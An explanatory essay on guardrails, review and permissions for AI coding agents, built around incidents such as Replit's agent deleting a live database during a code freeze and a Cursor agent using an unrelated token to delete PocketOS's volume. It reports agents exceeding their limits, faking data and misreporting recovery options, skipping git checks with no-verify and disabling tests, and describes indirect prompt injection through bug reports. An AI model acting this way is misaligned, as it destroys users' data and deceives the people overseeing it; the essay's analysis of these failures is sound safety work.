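# How software engineers argue about guardrails, review and productivity for AI coding agents

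## What coding agents do and what engineers mean by control

A coding agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can edit files, run commands and react to the results. Earlier assistants suggested a line or a block of code for a person to try out, whereas an agent can run the code itself. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison treats the ability to execute code as an agent's defining capability, since without it a model's output is "of limited value". Well-known coding agents include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Copilot from GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site.

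By late 2026, agents could work for hours without a person at the keyboard, and vendors had begun to automate the checks on their work too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a setting that drops most requests for human approval, which makes it practical to leave a model running on a large task. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) announces that administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the approvals a change needs.

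### Three failing tests, step by step

Anthropic's documentation gives a small example. A developer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file of authentication code. The program around the model sends it this request and a list of available tools. The model first requests to run `npm test`. The program runs the command and adds the result, three failures, to the model's input. On the next pass, the model requests the text of auth.ts and the matching test file. It then requests an edit to auth.ts and another run of the tests, and all three pass. Its fourth output is a short report with no tool request, which ends the loop.

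Engineers use the word "harness" for everything around the model that lets it do engineering work, including instructions, tools, permissions, tests and feedback. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of 2026 teaching slides from the University of Texas at Austin, divides each step among three layers. The model chooses an action, the harness checks the request against its rules and passes it on, and the operating system runs the process. Nothing on disk changes until the harness acts, so the harness can refuse any request the model makes.

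The harness also affects how well the agent performs. The slides cite a test in which LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, kept the model fixed and changed only the harness. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The change that helped most was a rule requiring the agent to run a check on its work before finishing. Under the old harness, the agent had reread its own code, judged it fine and stopped. This is one vendor's result on one benchmark, but it makes it hard to attribute what an agent does to the model alone.

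The loop's limited memory affects how well developers can control an agent. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the harness for OpenAI's agent appends each tool's output to the text that the model receives next. When the text nears the maximum length the model can take in, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost in the summary, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness sends again with every request.

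A guardrail is any limit or check on what an agent may do or what code may pass. Some guardrails are written instructions, which work only if they are still in the model's input and the model follows them. Software enforces others. A sandbox, for example, is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach. Codex uses both kinds. Bolin describes a message to the model explaining its sandbox and when to ask for permission. The sandbox itself confines the commands that the model runs through Codex's own shell tool, but it doesn't cover tools that a user connects from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

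Inside the loop, a developer can forbid particular tools, cap the number of passes or the money spent, or install a hook, a piece of code that inspects each request and can reject it. A cap of two passes would have ended the auth.ts run before the edit. Rejecting a request does not end the run. According to Anthropic, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. An agent blocked from using one command may therefore still reach the same outcome another way.

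A permission prompt asks a person to approve a command or edit before the tool carries it out. Claude Code long relied on these prompts by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. The company reports that users approve 97% of prompts. This is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems, because most of the commands were probably harmless, as Anthropic concedes. Still, it suggests that prompting for every action is a poor way to find the few bad ones. Auto mode instead uses a classifier, a program that judges each action and blocks those it rates as risky. When the company first released the mode as a preview, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* cautioned that the classifier might allow some risky actions, for instance where the user's intent was ambiguous, and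 still recommended isolated environments.

### From edit to deployment

After a change passes its tests on one machine, it still goes through several steps before it reaches customers. In most professional projects, the author first submits it as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes to be checked before anyone merges it into the project. Continuous integration then builds and tests the proposal automatically. In code review, a person or a program reads the change and approves it or asks for more work. Deployment follows the merge and releases the new code to the systems that customers use.

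GitHub's rules for its own cloud agent show where someone can stop this sequence. The agent works in GitHub's temporary, firewalled environment and can push code to only one branch, a line of changes kept separate from the main code. Before it completes the pull request, programs scan the new code for security flaws and exposed passwords and keys, and check any added packages against a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities. The pull request opens as a draft, which the agent cannot mark as ready, approve or merge. The person who requested the work cannot approve it either. Otherwise, a developer could have an agent write a change and then approve it as if a colleague had written it.

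Continuous integration on GitHub has its own approval step. By default, a person must look at the agent's change and click a button before the tests run. The jobs that build and test code often hold credentials, and GitHub warns that unreviewed agent code could use them to gain write access to the project or read its secrets. The approval step delays the feedback that would show whether the change works. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (March 2026) describes a setting that lets administrators remove the step and accept the risk.

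Before code is merged, a project can require a set number of approvals, approval from the owners of the affected code, and passing results on named tests. It can also cancel an approval if the code changes afterwards. GitHub's *About protected branches* documents these settings and several gaps in them. By default, they do not apply to administrators. A required test that reports "skipped" counts as passed. Any person or connected program with write access can set a test's result, unless an administrator has required the result to come from a particular app.

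Software can also review code. In August, GitHub (2026) extended its review program to pull requests written by bots, including its own agent. The approvals that GitHub introduced five days later are off by default, and administrators can limit them to chosen parts of a project. According to GitHub's documentation, a human must review and merge drafts by its cloud agent. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes further rules for deployment, which can hold a release until a named person or team approves it, delay it, or accept code only from certain branches.

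All of these gates apply to changes submitted as pull requests, but an agent with the password to a live database can alter customer data without opening one.

### Three questions inside the word "control"

That gap is a reason to separate three questions that practitioners often merge: what the agent is allowed to do, whether its code is correct, and whether the team benefits.

Permissions, sandboxes and credentials determine what an agent may do. Any harm from its actions happens when a command runs, so a review the next morning comes too late to prevent it. Even a tight sandbox doesn't show whether the code written inside it is good.

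Engineers use tests, continuous integration and review to check whether the code is right. In the auth.ts example, success means that three tests pass. Faults that those tests don't cover would remain, and the tool that edited auth.ts could as easily have edited the test file until it passed. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent hands back something "it believes works", and the person then checks it. *Coding agent fundamentals* separates approving a plan from accepting the result, which a hurried engineer may treat as one decision. Approving the plan settles whether this is the right change to make. Accepting the result requires evidence that the change did what was planned, and the slides advise engineers to name that evidence before they have "a diff to like" (a diff is the list of altered lines).

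Whether the team gains depends on uplift, the change in a person's speed or output caused by using AI. The time colleagues spend on review counts against any gain. So does comprehension debt, the gap between the code a team owns and the code its members understand, which may not show up until something breaks.

Anthropic's case for auto mode combines questions of safety and productivity. Alongside safety data, the August announcement reports that auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests among business customers that adopted it. The engineers who chose the setting may already have been heavier users, and a count of pull requests does not measure how many were correct or worth having. Even if the figure is accurate, it is not evidence that the classifier catches dangerous commands.

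Two terms for working with coding agents also imply positions on these questions. Vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025, means accepting what a model writes without reading the code. Agentic engineering means developing software professionally with coding agents while remaining responsible for the result. Willison wants to reserve "vibe coding" for unreviewed, prototype-quality work, while others apply it to any code that a model writes.

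### How far to trust what practitioners write

Most of this argument takes place in grey literature, which is material published outside academic journals, such as engineering blogs, talks and forum threads. Researchers use it, in one case analysing 3,100 practitioner texts, because it appears quickly and often comes from the people who did the work. But its writers are not a representative sample of programmers, and many of them have something to sell.

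For *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) searched for first-hand accounts of vibe coding and kept 101 of the 154 sources they found. They extracted 518 passages about motives, experiences, code quality and checking. Speed was the motive in 62% of the passages on motivation. Of the passages on quality, 68% described the code as fast but flawed, and of those on checking, 36% described skipping it.

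These are percentages of passages, not of developers. One article could supply several passages, and some came from reporters describing other people. Fawzy and colleagues also deliberately excluded experienced developers who applied critical oversight and did not skip checks, so the 36% is not an estimate of how often professionals skip testing. They acknowledge that their sources come from people who chose to share their stories online. They screened out promotional content, but some sources with a commercial interest remained. One of their examples of speed, 140,000 lines of code with tests and documentation in under 15 days, comes from a list of the ten best vibe coding tools on the website of DigitalOcean, a cloud-hosting company.

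A larger review tried to grade the evidence. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, combined academic and grey sources under one protocol and ended with 266, of which 190 were grey. "Grey" is a broad class here, since 78 of the 190 were preprints, research papers that had not gone through peer review. The authors scored each grey source for credibility and barred 73 from supporting any claim about outcomes, failures or safeguards. These were the lowest scorers, together with all social media posts, videos, vendor documentation and journalism. (The review also restates the 62% and 68% from Fawzy and colleagues as shares of practitioners, which shows how easily the slip happens.)

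Some of the expected bias remains after this filter. Productivity came up in 109 of the 159 sources that counted toward outcomes, and 22 of the 109 asserted an effect without data or even a reported impression. Siddeeq and colleagues compared the better empirical sources on short-term productivity. Excluding those that found no effect, 21 of 28 grey sources reported a gain, compared with 13 of 23 peer-reviewed ones. That difference is consistent with a bias toward enthusiasts, although the numbers are small and the two groups may have studied different tools and tasks. Grey sources were only slightly less likely than peer-reviewed ones to measure any outcome (51% against 56%).

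Timing may distort the picture more. Short-term productivity appears in 105 of the 159 sources and long-term productivity in eight. An early adopter can report a fast first month long before anyone knows how hard the code is to maintain. Of the 19 better sources that reported a gain or a loss in long-term maintainability, 15 reported a loss. These counts don't measure the size of any effect, and they depend on judgement. When a second researcher independently coded whether each source reported a gain or a loss, agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

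Practitioner writing is most useful for showing that something happened and how. An engineer's account of a failure can show that the failure is possible, and a vendor's manual can show what a setting is designed to do. Neither shows how often failures happen or whether a guardrail prevents harm. The evidence on guardrails is especially thin. Siddeeq and colleagues classified 272 mentions of safeguards, of which 149 only recommended the safeguard, 85 described it in use and 38 evaluated it. Sixteen of the 38 evaluations found a benefit, eight found a benefit that was partial or came with drawbacks, four found that the safeguard failed or left the problem in place, and ten gave no separate result. Only one of the 38 tested a sandbox.

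## The Replit database deletion and the guardrails engineers proposed

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin. Replit is a service that lets people build and host software by describing what they want, and Lemkin's company, SaaStr, runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin was vibe coding an app around a directory of business contacts and posting about it on X, so most of the record comes from him.

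On 17 July, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin called Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used", according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), although he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan. A day later he complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and reports. Then he found that the database was gone. According to SaaStr, it had held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

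Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). According to SaaStr, he warned the agent about the freeze eleven times in capital letters. In The Register's report, however, the eleven warnings seem to be about a different problem, the 4,000 fictional people the agent had created.

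When he asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission and had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. It also wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds" (Fortune, 2025). These replies are poor evidence of the cause, because a model generates explanations of its past actions the same way it generates any other text. Here it was also responding to an angry question that already contained the accusation.

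The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback could not restore the database and that every version was gone. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback covering database changes, but according to SaaStr the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject. Fortune credits Lemkin with restoring the data, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* describes the app as a demo that held real data and puts Lemkin's loss at about 100 hours of work.

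### What Replit changed

At the time, Replit gave each app a single database for preview, testing and live use. The agent needed write access for ordinary development work, so it could also write to the live records. SaaStr accepts some of the blame because it never imagined that preview and testing shared a database with live use.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Over that weekend the company began giving apps separate development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that changes now go to the development database until a developer moves them into production by hand. NDTV reported that Masad also announced a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes without risking their code, and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. By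 2026, Replit's *Data recovery* described how users could restore the development database to a saved checkpoint and the production database to an earlier point in time, with seven days of history on the Core plan.

Lemkin kept using the product. On 20 July he wrote that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze, and added that the agent had broken his latest freeze seconds after he posted. In its review of the fixes, SaaStr says that separate databases would have prevented the deletion entirely, but doubts that a planning mode amounts to a freeze. That doubt seems fair, since the protection lasts only while the user stays in the mode.

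### Instructions and enforced limits

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in a chat, and no program checked the agent's commands against it. If an agent's database account lacks permission to delete tables, the database will return an error every time the agent tries to delete one, whether or not the instruction is still in the model's input. Enforced limits can also fail through bugs or bad configuration, but an engineer can test them by trying the forbidden command. Testing a written instruction is less reliable because a model that obeyed it once may not obey it again.

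The limit also has to cover the action that does the damage. A company can enforce a code freeze by locking its project's main branch, but that would not have saved Lemkin's records, because the agent destroyed them with a database command that required no code changes.

### Two deletions in 2026

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account of the loss, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent belonged to the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, when it found a credential that did not match. It then found an API token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. It used the token to ask the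 hosting company Railway to delete the storage volume that held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

In this case too, the agent was working under written rules. It was never to guess, and it was not to run destructive git commands unless the user requested them. Git is the program that records changes to code, so the second rule applied to a storage volume only by analogy. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

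Unlike Lemkin, PocketOS had separate environments, but the token worked in both. Crane had created it to manage web domains and did not know it could delete volumes. He wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited powers. Railway disputes this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens tied to one workspace or project, which Railway's *Public API* also documents. He concedes that the choice was not obvious to someone creating a token. These narrower tokens limit where a token works, but Crane also wanted limits on what it can do.

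Railway's backups of the volume disappeared from view along with it. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent a Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and the company keeps further copies off-site for disasters. He also says that customers already had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but the same request from a program took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions requested by programs could also be undone for 48 hours.

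A deletion that July more closely resembled Lemkin's. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about a personal website. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a database's structure, and named the live database as the "shadow" copy. Prisma treats a shadow database as disposable and wipes it before rebuilding the structure. The reset affected all 22 tables, and two disappeared completely because the old instructions Prisma rebuilt from did not include them. Backups and other sources restored much of the content, but the developer still had to rebuild part of the site.

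In all three cases, an agent doing development work could write to live data. Lemkin and the Reddit developer had not separated development from live data. PocketOS had, but one credential could bypass the separation. How often this happens is unknown. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents did harm without any attacker, but Cyera sells data security, and a list of failures doesn't show how many agents ran without incident.

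### Is an agent like a junior developer?

The Replit deletion soon became a stock example in talks. Patrick Wyatt opened *You wouldn't let a junior dev sling code at prod*, a 2025 talk for the technical publisher O'Reilly, with an imaginary phone call from a data centre: "The AI deleted the database. Yeah, again." Wyatt has made games professionally for 35 years, including Guild Wars. He argues that no team would let a new junior developer push code straight to production, so an agent needs guard rails too. He compares the agent to a junior with a PhD, who knows a vast number of facts but needs guidance.

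Wyatt described his own guardrails, which are scripts that build and test the code and check for stray passwords before git records a change. One of his agents bypassed them by adding `no-verify`, an option that makes git skip such scripts. Agents have also disabled failing tests. Wyatt would rather remove the option by having the coding agent hand its work to a second agent that can only try to commit it. The first agent would have no other way to commit. He said he had been too busy to explore the idea.

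Comparing an agent to a new colleague works well as advice about access, because neither needs permission to delete customer records to fix a staging problem. The comparison describes how agents behave less reliably.

A senior colleague might notice a junior engineer heading for trouble, but an agent's nine-second deletion is too fast for anyone to step in. In the conference talk *When Your AI Agent Has Keys to Production*, Nicky Pike (2026) argues that company security systems recognise only two kinds of user: people, who are slow and individually accountable, and applications, which are fast but predictable. Agents act on their own, as people do, but at the speed of applications.

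Agents also don't learn from a disaster as a person would. A junior engineer who had wiped a database would probably be careful for years, but a model's weights don't change because of one customer's incident, and its next session contains only what the harness supplies. Lemkin's agent broke another freeze two days after he first reported the deletion.

Abdelwahab adds that a person understands the difference between "production" and "staging" even when the software treats them alike, and that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. The first point fits the PocketOS case. The second is less certain, because the agent in the July 2026 deletion stopped within minutes and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. People also delete things by accident, which is presumably why Railway's dashboard had an undo period. Railway also has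 some interest in an explanation that focuses on the agent.

Comparing an agent to a junior developer is weakest on responsibility, because it makes it easier to blame the agent, which can't be held responsible. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, advises developers to treat AI "as a tool, not a colleague". Every change needs a human owner, who remains responsible even if an agent wrote all of it.

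### The layers and their gaps

Practitioners recommend using several guardrails together, because each has gaps. The easiest to set up is a file of standing instructions, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. It prevents errors caused by missing information, for instance about which database is live, but it can't block a command. OWASP advises teams to review these files as strictly as their build systems, because a malicious pull request, or the agent itself, could insert instructions that affect every later session.

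Software enforces command lists. An allow list permits only the commands on it, and a deny list blocks only those someone thought to include. A deny list might well omit `curl`, the common tool for sending web requests that the PocketOS agent used. A list that blocked the usual database deletion commands, `drop` and `truncate`, would have allowed `prisma migrate diff`, though blocking every `prisma migrate` command would have stopped it. Allow lists are stricter, but an agent that is allowed to write and run scripts can put almost any command in a script.

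A sandbox limits what those scripts can reach. Wyatt built two for Macs. One runs the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is slow to start and uses a lot of memory. The other runs it in a restricted user account with access only to folders he chooses. Either could keep an agent away from a token stored elsewhere on the disk, but they would not have helped Lemkin, because his agent and database were both inside Replit's own environment.

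A separate folder is not a sandbox if it links to the real files. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a developer told Claude Code to modify only a test copy of a project, and the agent deleted roughly 48,000 of the real files in 103 seconds. The cause was a Windows junction, a folder that links to another place on the disk, as SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* also reported. A container that held only the copy would probably have protected the originals.

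Narrow credentials protect systems that the agent can reach over a network. OWASP recommends temporary credentials that cover only the current task, and Pike compares them to a hotel keycard that stops working at checkout. A token restricted to web domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. But a credential has to permit the agent's work, so an agent allowed to update customer records can still update them wrongly. Short lifetimes mainly protect against stolen or forgotten tokens. A token that expired after an hour would still have allowed the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

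Separate development and production systems let an agent make mistakes on data that nobody needs. The risk then comes when changes move from development to production. A script that removes a column from a table may run perfectly on test data and still destroy live information. Replit's new design had a person approve those changes, but that person may do so as absent-mindedly as the Claude Code users who clicked through permission prompts. Digital Watch also reported that Replit planned to let its agent help move data between the two systems, which would involve the agent in the riskiest step again.

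Backups and rollback can make a deletion recoverable if the agent cannot delete the copies too. In November 2026 Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to the law professor William Baude, who had asked it to renumber pages. Cross reports that Baude recovered them because Dropbox kept earlier versions where the agent could not reach them. The owner also has to know that the copies exist and how to restore them, and should not rely on the agent for this. Lemkin told Fortune that, with what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim about the database. Backups miss any changes made after the last copy, and they cannot undo a leak, such as an agent sending a password to a stranger.

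### The lethal trifecta

That last danger is the subject of Willison's "lethal trifecta", his name for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world.

OWASP describes how such an attack can start with a bug report on a public project. The attacker hides instructions in the report, and a developer asks the agent to "fix issue #123". When the agent reads the report, the hidden instructions enter the model's input alongside the developer's request, and models have no reliable way to tell the two apart. If the instructions are to find the project's passwords and send them to a certain web address, an agent with all three abilities may do it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The instructions can also be in documentation, error messages or web pages. A junior developer who found such instructions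 in a bug report would probably be suspicious, so the comparison fails here too.

Removing any one of the three abilities blocks the theft, but coding agents are hard to use without them. They need the project's code, read packages and documentation written by strangers, and download and upload over the network. Pike says every useful coding agent has all three.

In Lemkin's case, no outsider planted instructions and no data left the system. An accident like his requires only an agent with write access to something valuable, so a team could cut its agent off from the internet, show it only trusted files, and still lose a database table. An attacker who wants to destroy data also needs to get instructions in front of such an agent, but doesn't need a way to get anything out.

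Pike's talk shows how easily the two problems are confused. None of its three incidents involves an agent damaging a live system by mistake, although the title suggests an agent loose in production. In one, Google's agent found a flaw in the database software SQLite. In another, attackers used Claude Code for espionage. The third was a worm that spread through packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and stole credentials. Pike draws five recommendations from these incidents: isolated workspaces, limits on outgoing traffic, a central gateway for model use, short-lived credentials and an audit trail. He does not include backups or undo periods. Pike works for Coder, which sells managed workspaces of the kind he recommends.

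His claim that the five "walls" stop all three attacks is also overstated. An audit trail records what an agent did, which helps an investigation but doesn't block the action. The traffic limits are meant to allow a company's own GitHub projects and block an attacker's, but both are on github.com, so a filter that checks only the domain would treat them the same way.

Some measures protect against both errors and attacks. OWASP, which writes mainly with attackers in mind, tells teams not to let agents reach production credentials from a development environment. Following this rule would leave less for an attacker to steal through an injected instruction, and it would have kept the PocketOS agent from finding a token.

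## Thirty public reports of agents crossing a limit

Lemkin and Crane relied on written rules that no program enforced. Users who set firmer limits can still be wrong about what those limits cover. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes in which a coding agent did not behave as its user expected. The episodes come from GitHub issues, the public threads where users report software faults. Fourteen concern Claude Code, 12 concern Codex, and 4 concern Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent.

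Yan's main search returned 1,161 issues from January 2025 to early September 2026. A script ranked them by signs of a consequential action, a stated expectation and an attempt to step in. Yan, working alone, then screened 106 issues, 90 from the top of the ranking and 16 from an earlier search. To qualify, an issue had to show what the user wanted, what limit they expected, and an agent action or change of state with real consequences. It also had to show an apparent failure of either the limit or an attempt to stop or recover. Twenty-eight issues qualified, giving 30 reports because one thread held reports from three people.

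### What the users relied on

Yan uses the term "perceived control contract" for the limits that users believe are in force once they leave an agent to work without further approval. In 12 of the 30 episodes, the user's expectation came from documented product behaviour, in five from a control they had configured, in five from an instruction they had written, and in one from the agent's past behaviour. In the other seven, the user stated an expectation without giving a basis for it. Users tended to treat a sandbox rule and a sentence in a chat as parts of one boundary, although the two offer very different protection.

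Yan defined a gap as the difference between those believed limits and the enforcement that public evidence could establish, and sorted the gaps into four kinds.

The rarest kind of failure was a broken hard control, which occurred in three episodes. In one, a Gemini CLI user wrote rules forbidding the agent to delete git branches or run other dangerous commands. The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent still deleted a local branch twice. A contributor to the project reproduced the fault and found that the program loaded the rules but did not apply them to shell commands. The user restored the branch from a remote copy. This user had been more careful than most, but the listing showed only that the rules were loaded. Trying a forbidden command on a throwaway branch would have exposed the problem.

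Unclear enforcement was much more common, with 17 episodes. In these, the control existed and, in Yan's judgement, worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in project subfolders, as the documentation allowed. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool, but the agent was editing through shell commands, as its auto mode had instructed it to. One of those commands wrote an invisible character into a text file. The user noticed days later, when git began treating the file as binary data. By then the damaged file was in version control and the backups, so restoring from backup restored the corruption too.

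In five episodes, a user treated a soft instruction as a hard limit. Another Gemini CLI user asked the agent to leave recent files alone and to show a list of old, unused ones before deleting them. The agent deleted thousands of current notes, which had no backup. A commenter pointed out that the request had no punctuation and could be misread, so Yan doesn't count this as simple disobedience. A confirmation step enforced by the program would have protected the notes under either reading.

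The remaining five episodes involved an unseen capability, something the user did not know the software could do. In one, Claude Code included the user's sign-in email address in the model's input, and the address ended up in ten local commits (saved sets of changes in git). In another, a background feature woke a user's display 42 times overnight. Neither user had set a limit on the behaviour because neither knew the software could do it.

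### When the agent may not do what the user allowed

Hidden controls can also be too strict. In three episodes, the software blocked something the user had clearly authorised and offered no way forward. Users of Codex's desktop app had given it full access and told it never to ask for approval. It still refused to delete specific files and cache folders that they had checked beforehand, and gave only the message "blocked by policy". With approval requests turned off, they had no prompt where they could overrule the block. One user examined the app's internals and found that the policy came from a saved setting that differed from the one on screen.

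In a related case, Codex rejected a delegated review that the user had explicitly agreed to, because the consent came through another task's output rather than directly from the user. That rule is defensible because text from another task could carry a prompt injection. But the user couldn't see the rule, and Codex kept the denial only in memory, so nobody could look it up afterwards.

### Noticing, stopping and recovering

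None of the 30 reports described someone noticing a problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during the action, five after it but before it had further effects, and 16 only after damage had occurred. The selection rules almost guaranteed that no report would describe a problem caught beforehand, because a developer who spots a bad command in a permission prompt and rejects it has no accident to report. The 16 late discoveries are more informative, since the rules allowed reports from people who caught an action midway.

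People who stepped in often stopped the agent without fixing the problem. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then tried to reverse its changes with a git command that discards work, without checking whether the user had unsaved changes. A Codex user pressed Continue after a safety block, and the logs record 15 identical terminations. Interventions fully contained the problem in six of the 30 episodes, partly in eight and not at all in eight. Nobody tried to intervene in five, and three are unknown.

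Recovery could require working out which record of events was correct. After an interruption, some Codex users found that their task history had jumped back to an older point. The later work was still on disk, but they risked repeating it. Yan traced the cause in Codex's open-source code. Codex had stored a usage figure as a decimal, 82.0, in a record that its strict parser could not decode. It skipped the record and reused a number that was already taken, which froze the displayed history. The project merged a fix in September 2026 that prevents new cases but does not repair histories that are already stuck. Affected users had to edit the saved files by hand.

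Yan draws three design requirements from the episodes. An interface should show where a permission applies, including which component enforces it and what can switch it off. After a user stops the agent, it should show which actions were completed and which were cancelled. Before it offers a Continue button, it should show which version of the work a recovery will restore. These are proposals to test. A better display would not have been enough for the Gemini CLI user whose rules did nothing, since the display already showed them as active. For such cases, Yan asks for a record that the check ran at the moment of the action.

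### What thirty episodes cannot show

The counts cover only these episodes and are not failure rates. Yan chose cases that could be reconstructed in detail, which favours well-documented accidents and experienced users. Readers can't use the totals to rank the three products, because the totals reflect the search and selection as much as the software. The episodes come from 24 technical problems, so some describe the same fault. The last three batches of reading turned up four, four and five new problems, which suggests that more reading would have found more.

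An AI assistant proposed codes for the cases and drafted case notes, and Yan made the final decisions. No second person checked the coding, and Yan did not carry out a planned recoding of about a fifth of the cases. In 12 cases, the only evidence for the cause is the reporter's word. Someone reproduced the problem in 14 others, it was confirmed from source code in three, and a maintainer confirmed it in one.

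Yan argues from the ratio of 17 to three that most of these failures call for clearer controls, and that making existing controls more reliable would not fix them. This conclusion depends heavily on how the reports were classified. The 17 include two reports of the frozen Codex history, an ordinary bug with an ordinary fix. Many users would also call it a bug when safety rules fail to load during edits made the way the tool recommends. The episodes show that people misjudge what a control covers, but they are weaker evidence that broken software is the smaller problem.

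### What developers approve

A permission prompt seems to avoid much of this confusion because it concerns one specific action, but it only helps if the person reads it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about the code they review and the actions they approve. The researchers recruited 124 of them through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific, a paid research platform, in August and September 2026. Most respondents lived in the United States. The researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the 583 submissions they received as incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable.

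The survey asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review. About reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21% answered "often" or "very often". The highest share was 36%, for access to the internet and outside services. In total, 64% often approved at least one type this way. That figure includes people who did so for only one type, which may be reasonable where the action is familiar or harmless.

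Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully therefore do not necessarily review prompts carefully, and reviewing code would not have caught a deletion like Lemkin's.

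Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Of the surveyed developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show that hearing about accidents makes anyone careless, and only 46 people had heard of none, but it does suggest that hearing about accidents is a poor substitute for a better prompt.

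All of this is self-reported, and the survey did not ask which actions people had approved in advance through their settings. Some of the missing attention may also have gone to watching the agent work, since 57% of respondents said they watched its output and intervened when needed. Usage data suggest the same. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching lets a developer correct an agent that has misunderstood the task, which was the most common reason for intervening (65%), but it helps less against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

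### The argument about permission prompts

The argument for prompts is that the user knows what they meant. "Clean up the old branches" might mean the branches on one laptop or the ones a whole team shares, and asking the user settles which. A prompt also leaves the decision with the person responsible for the result.

An experiment Yan had run in August gives this view some support. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven. A second group was asked only about actions a model had escalated, which included all seven, and blocked 54%. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They had mostly chosen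 "ask me" as their rule, and when asked, they approved two thirds of the excess actions.

So people do refuse actions when the prompts are few and in plain language. Not every approval was a mistake. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers might welcome. The exercise took about 11 minutes, too short to resemble a working week with a coding agent.

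Developers face longer sessions and less readable prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time. One interviewee complained that agents stop saving time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described stopping review altogether with three hours left before a deadline.

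Anthropic measured the effect in a study it published when it made auto mode the default. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

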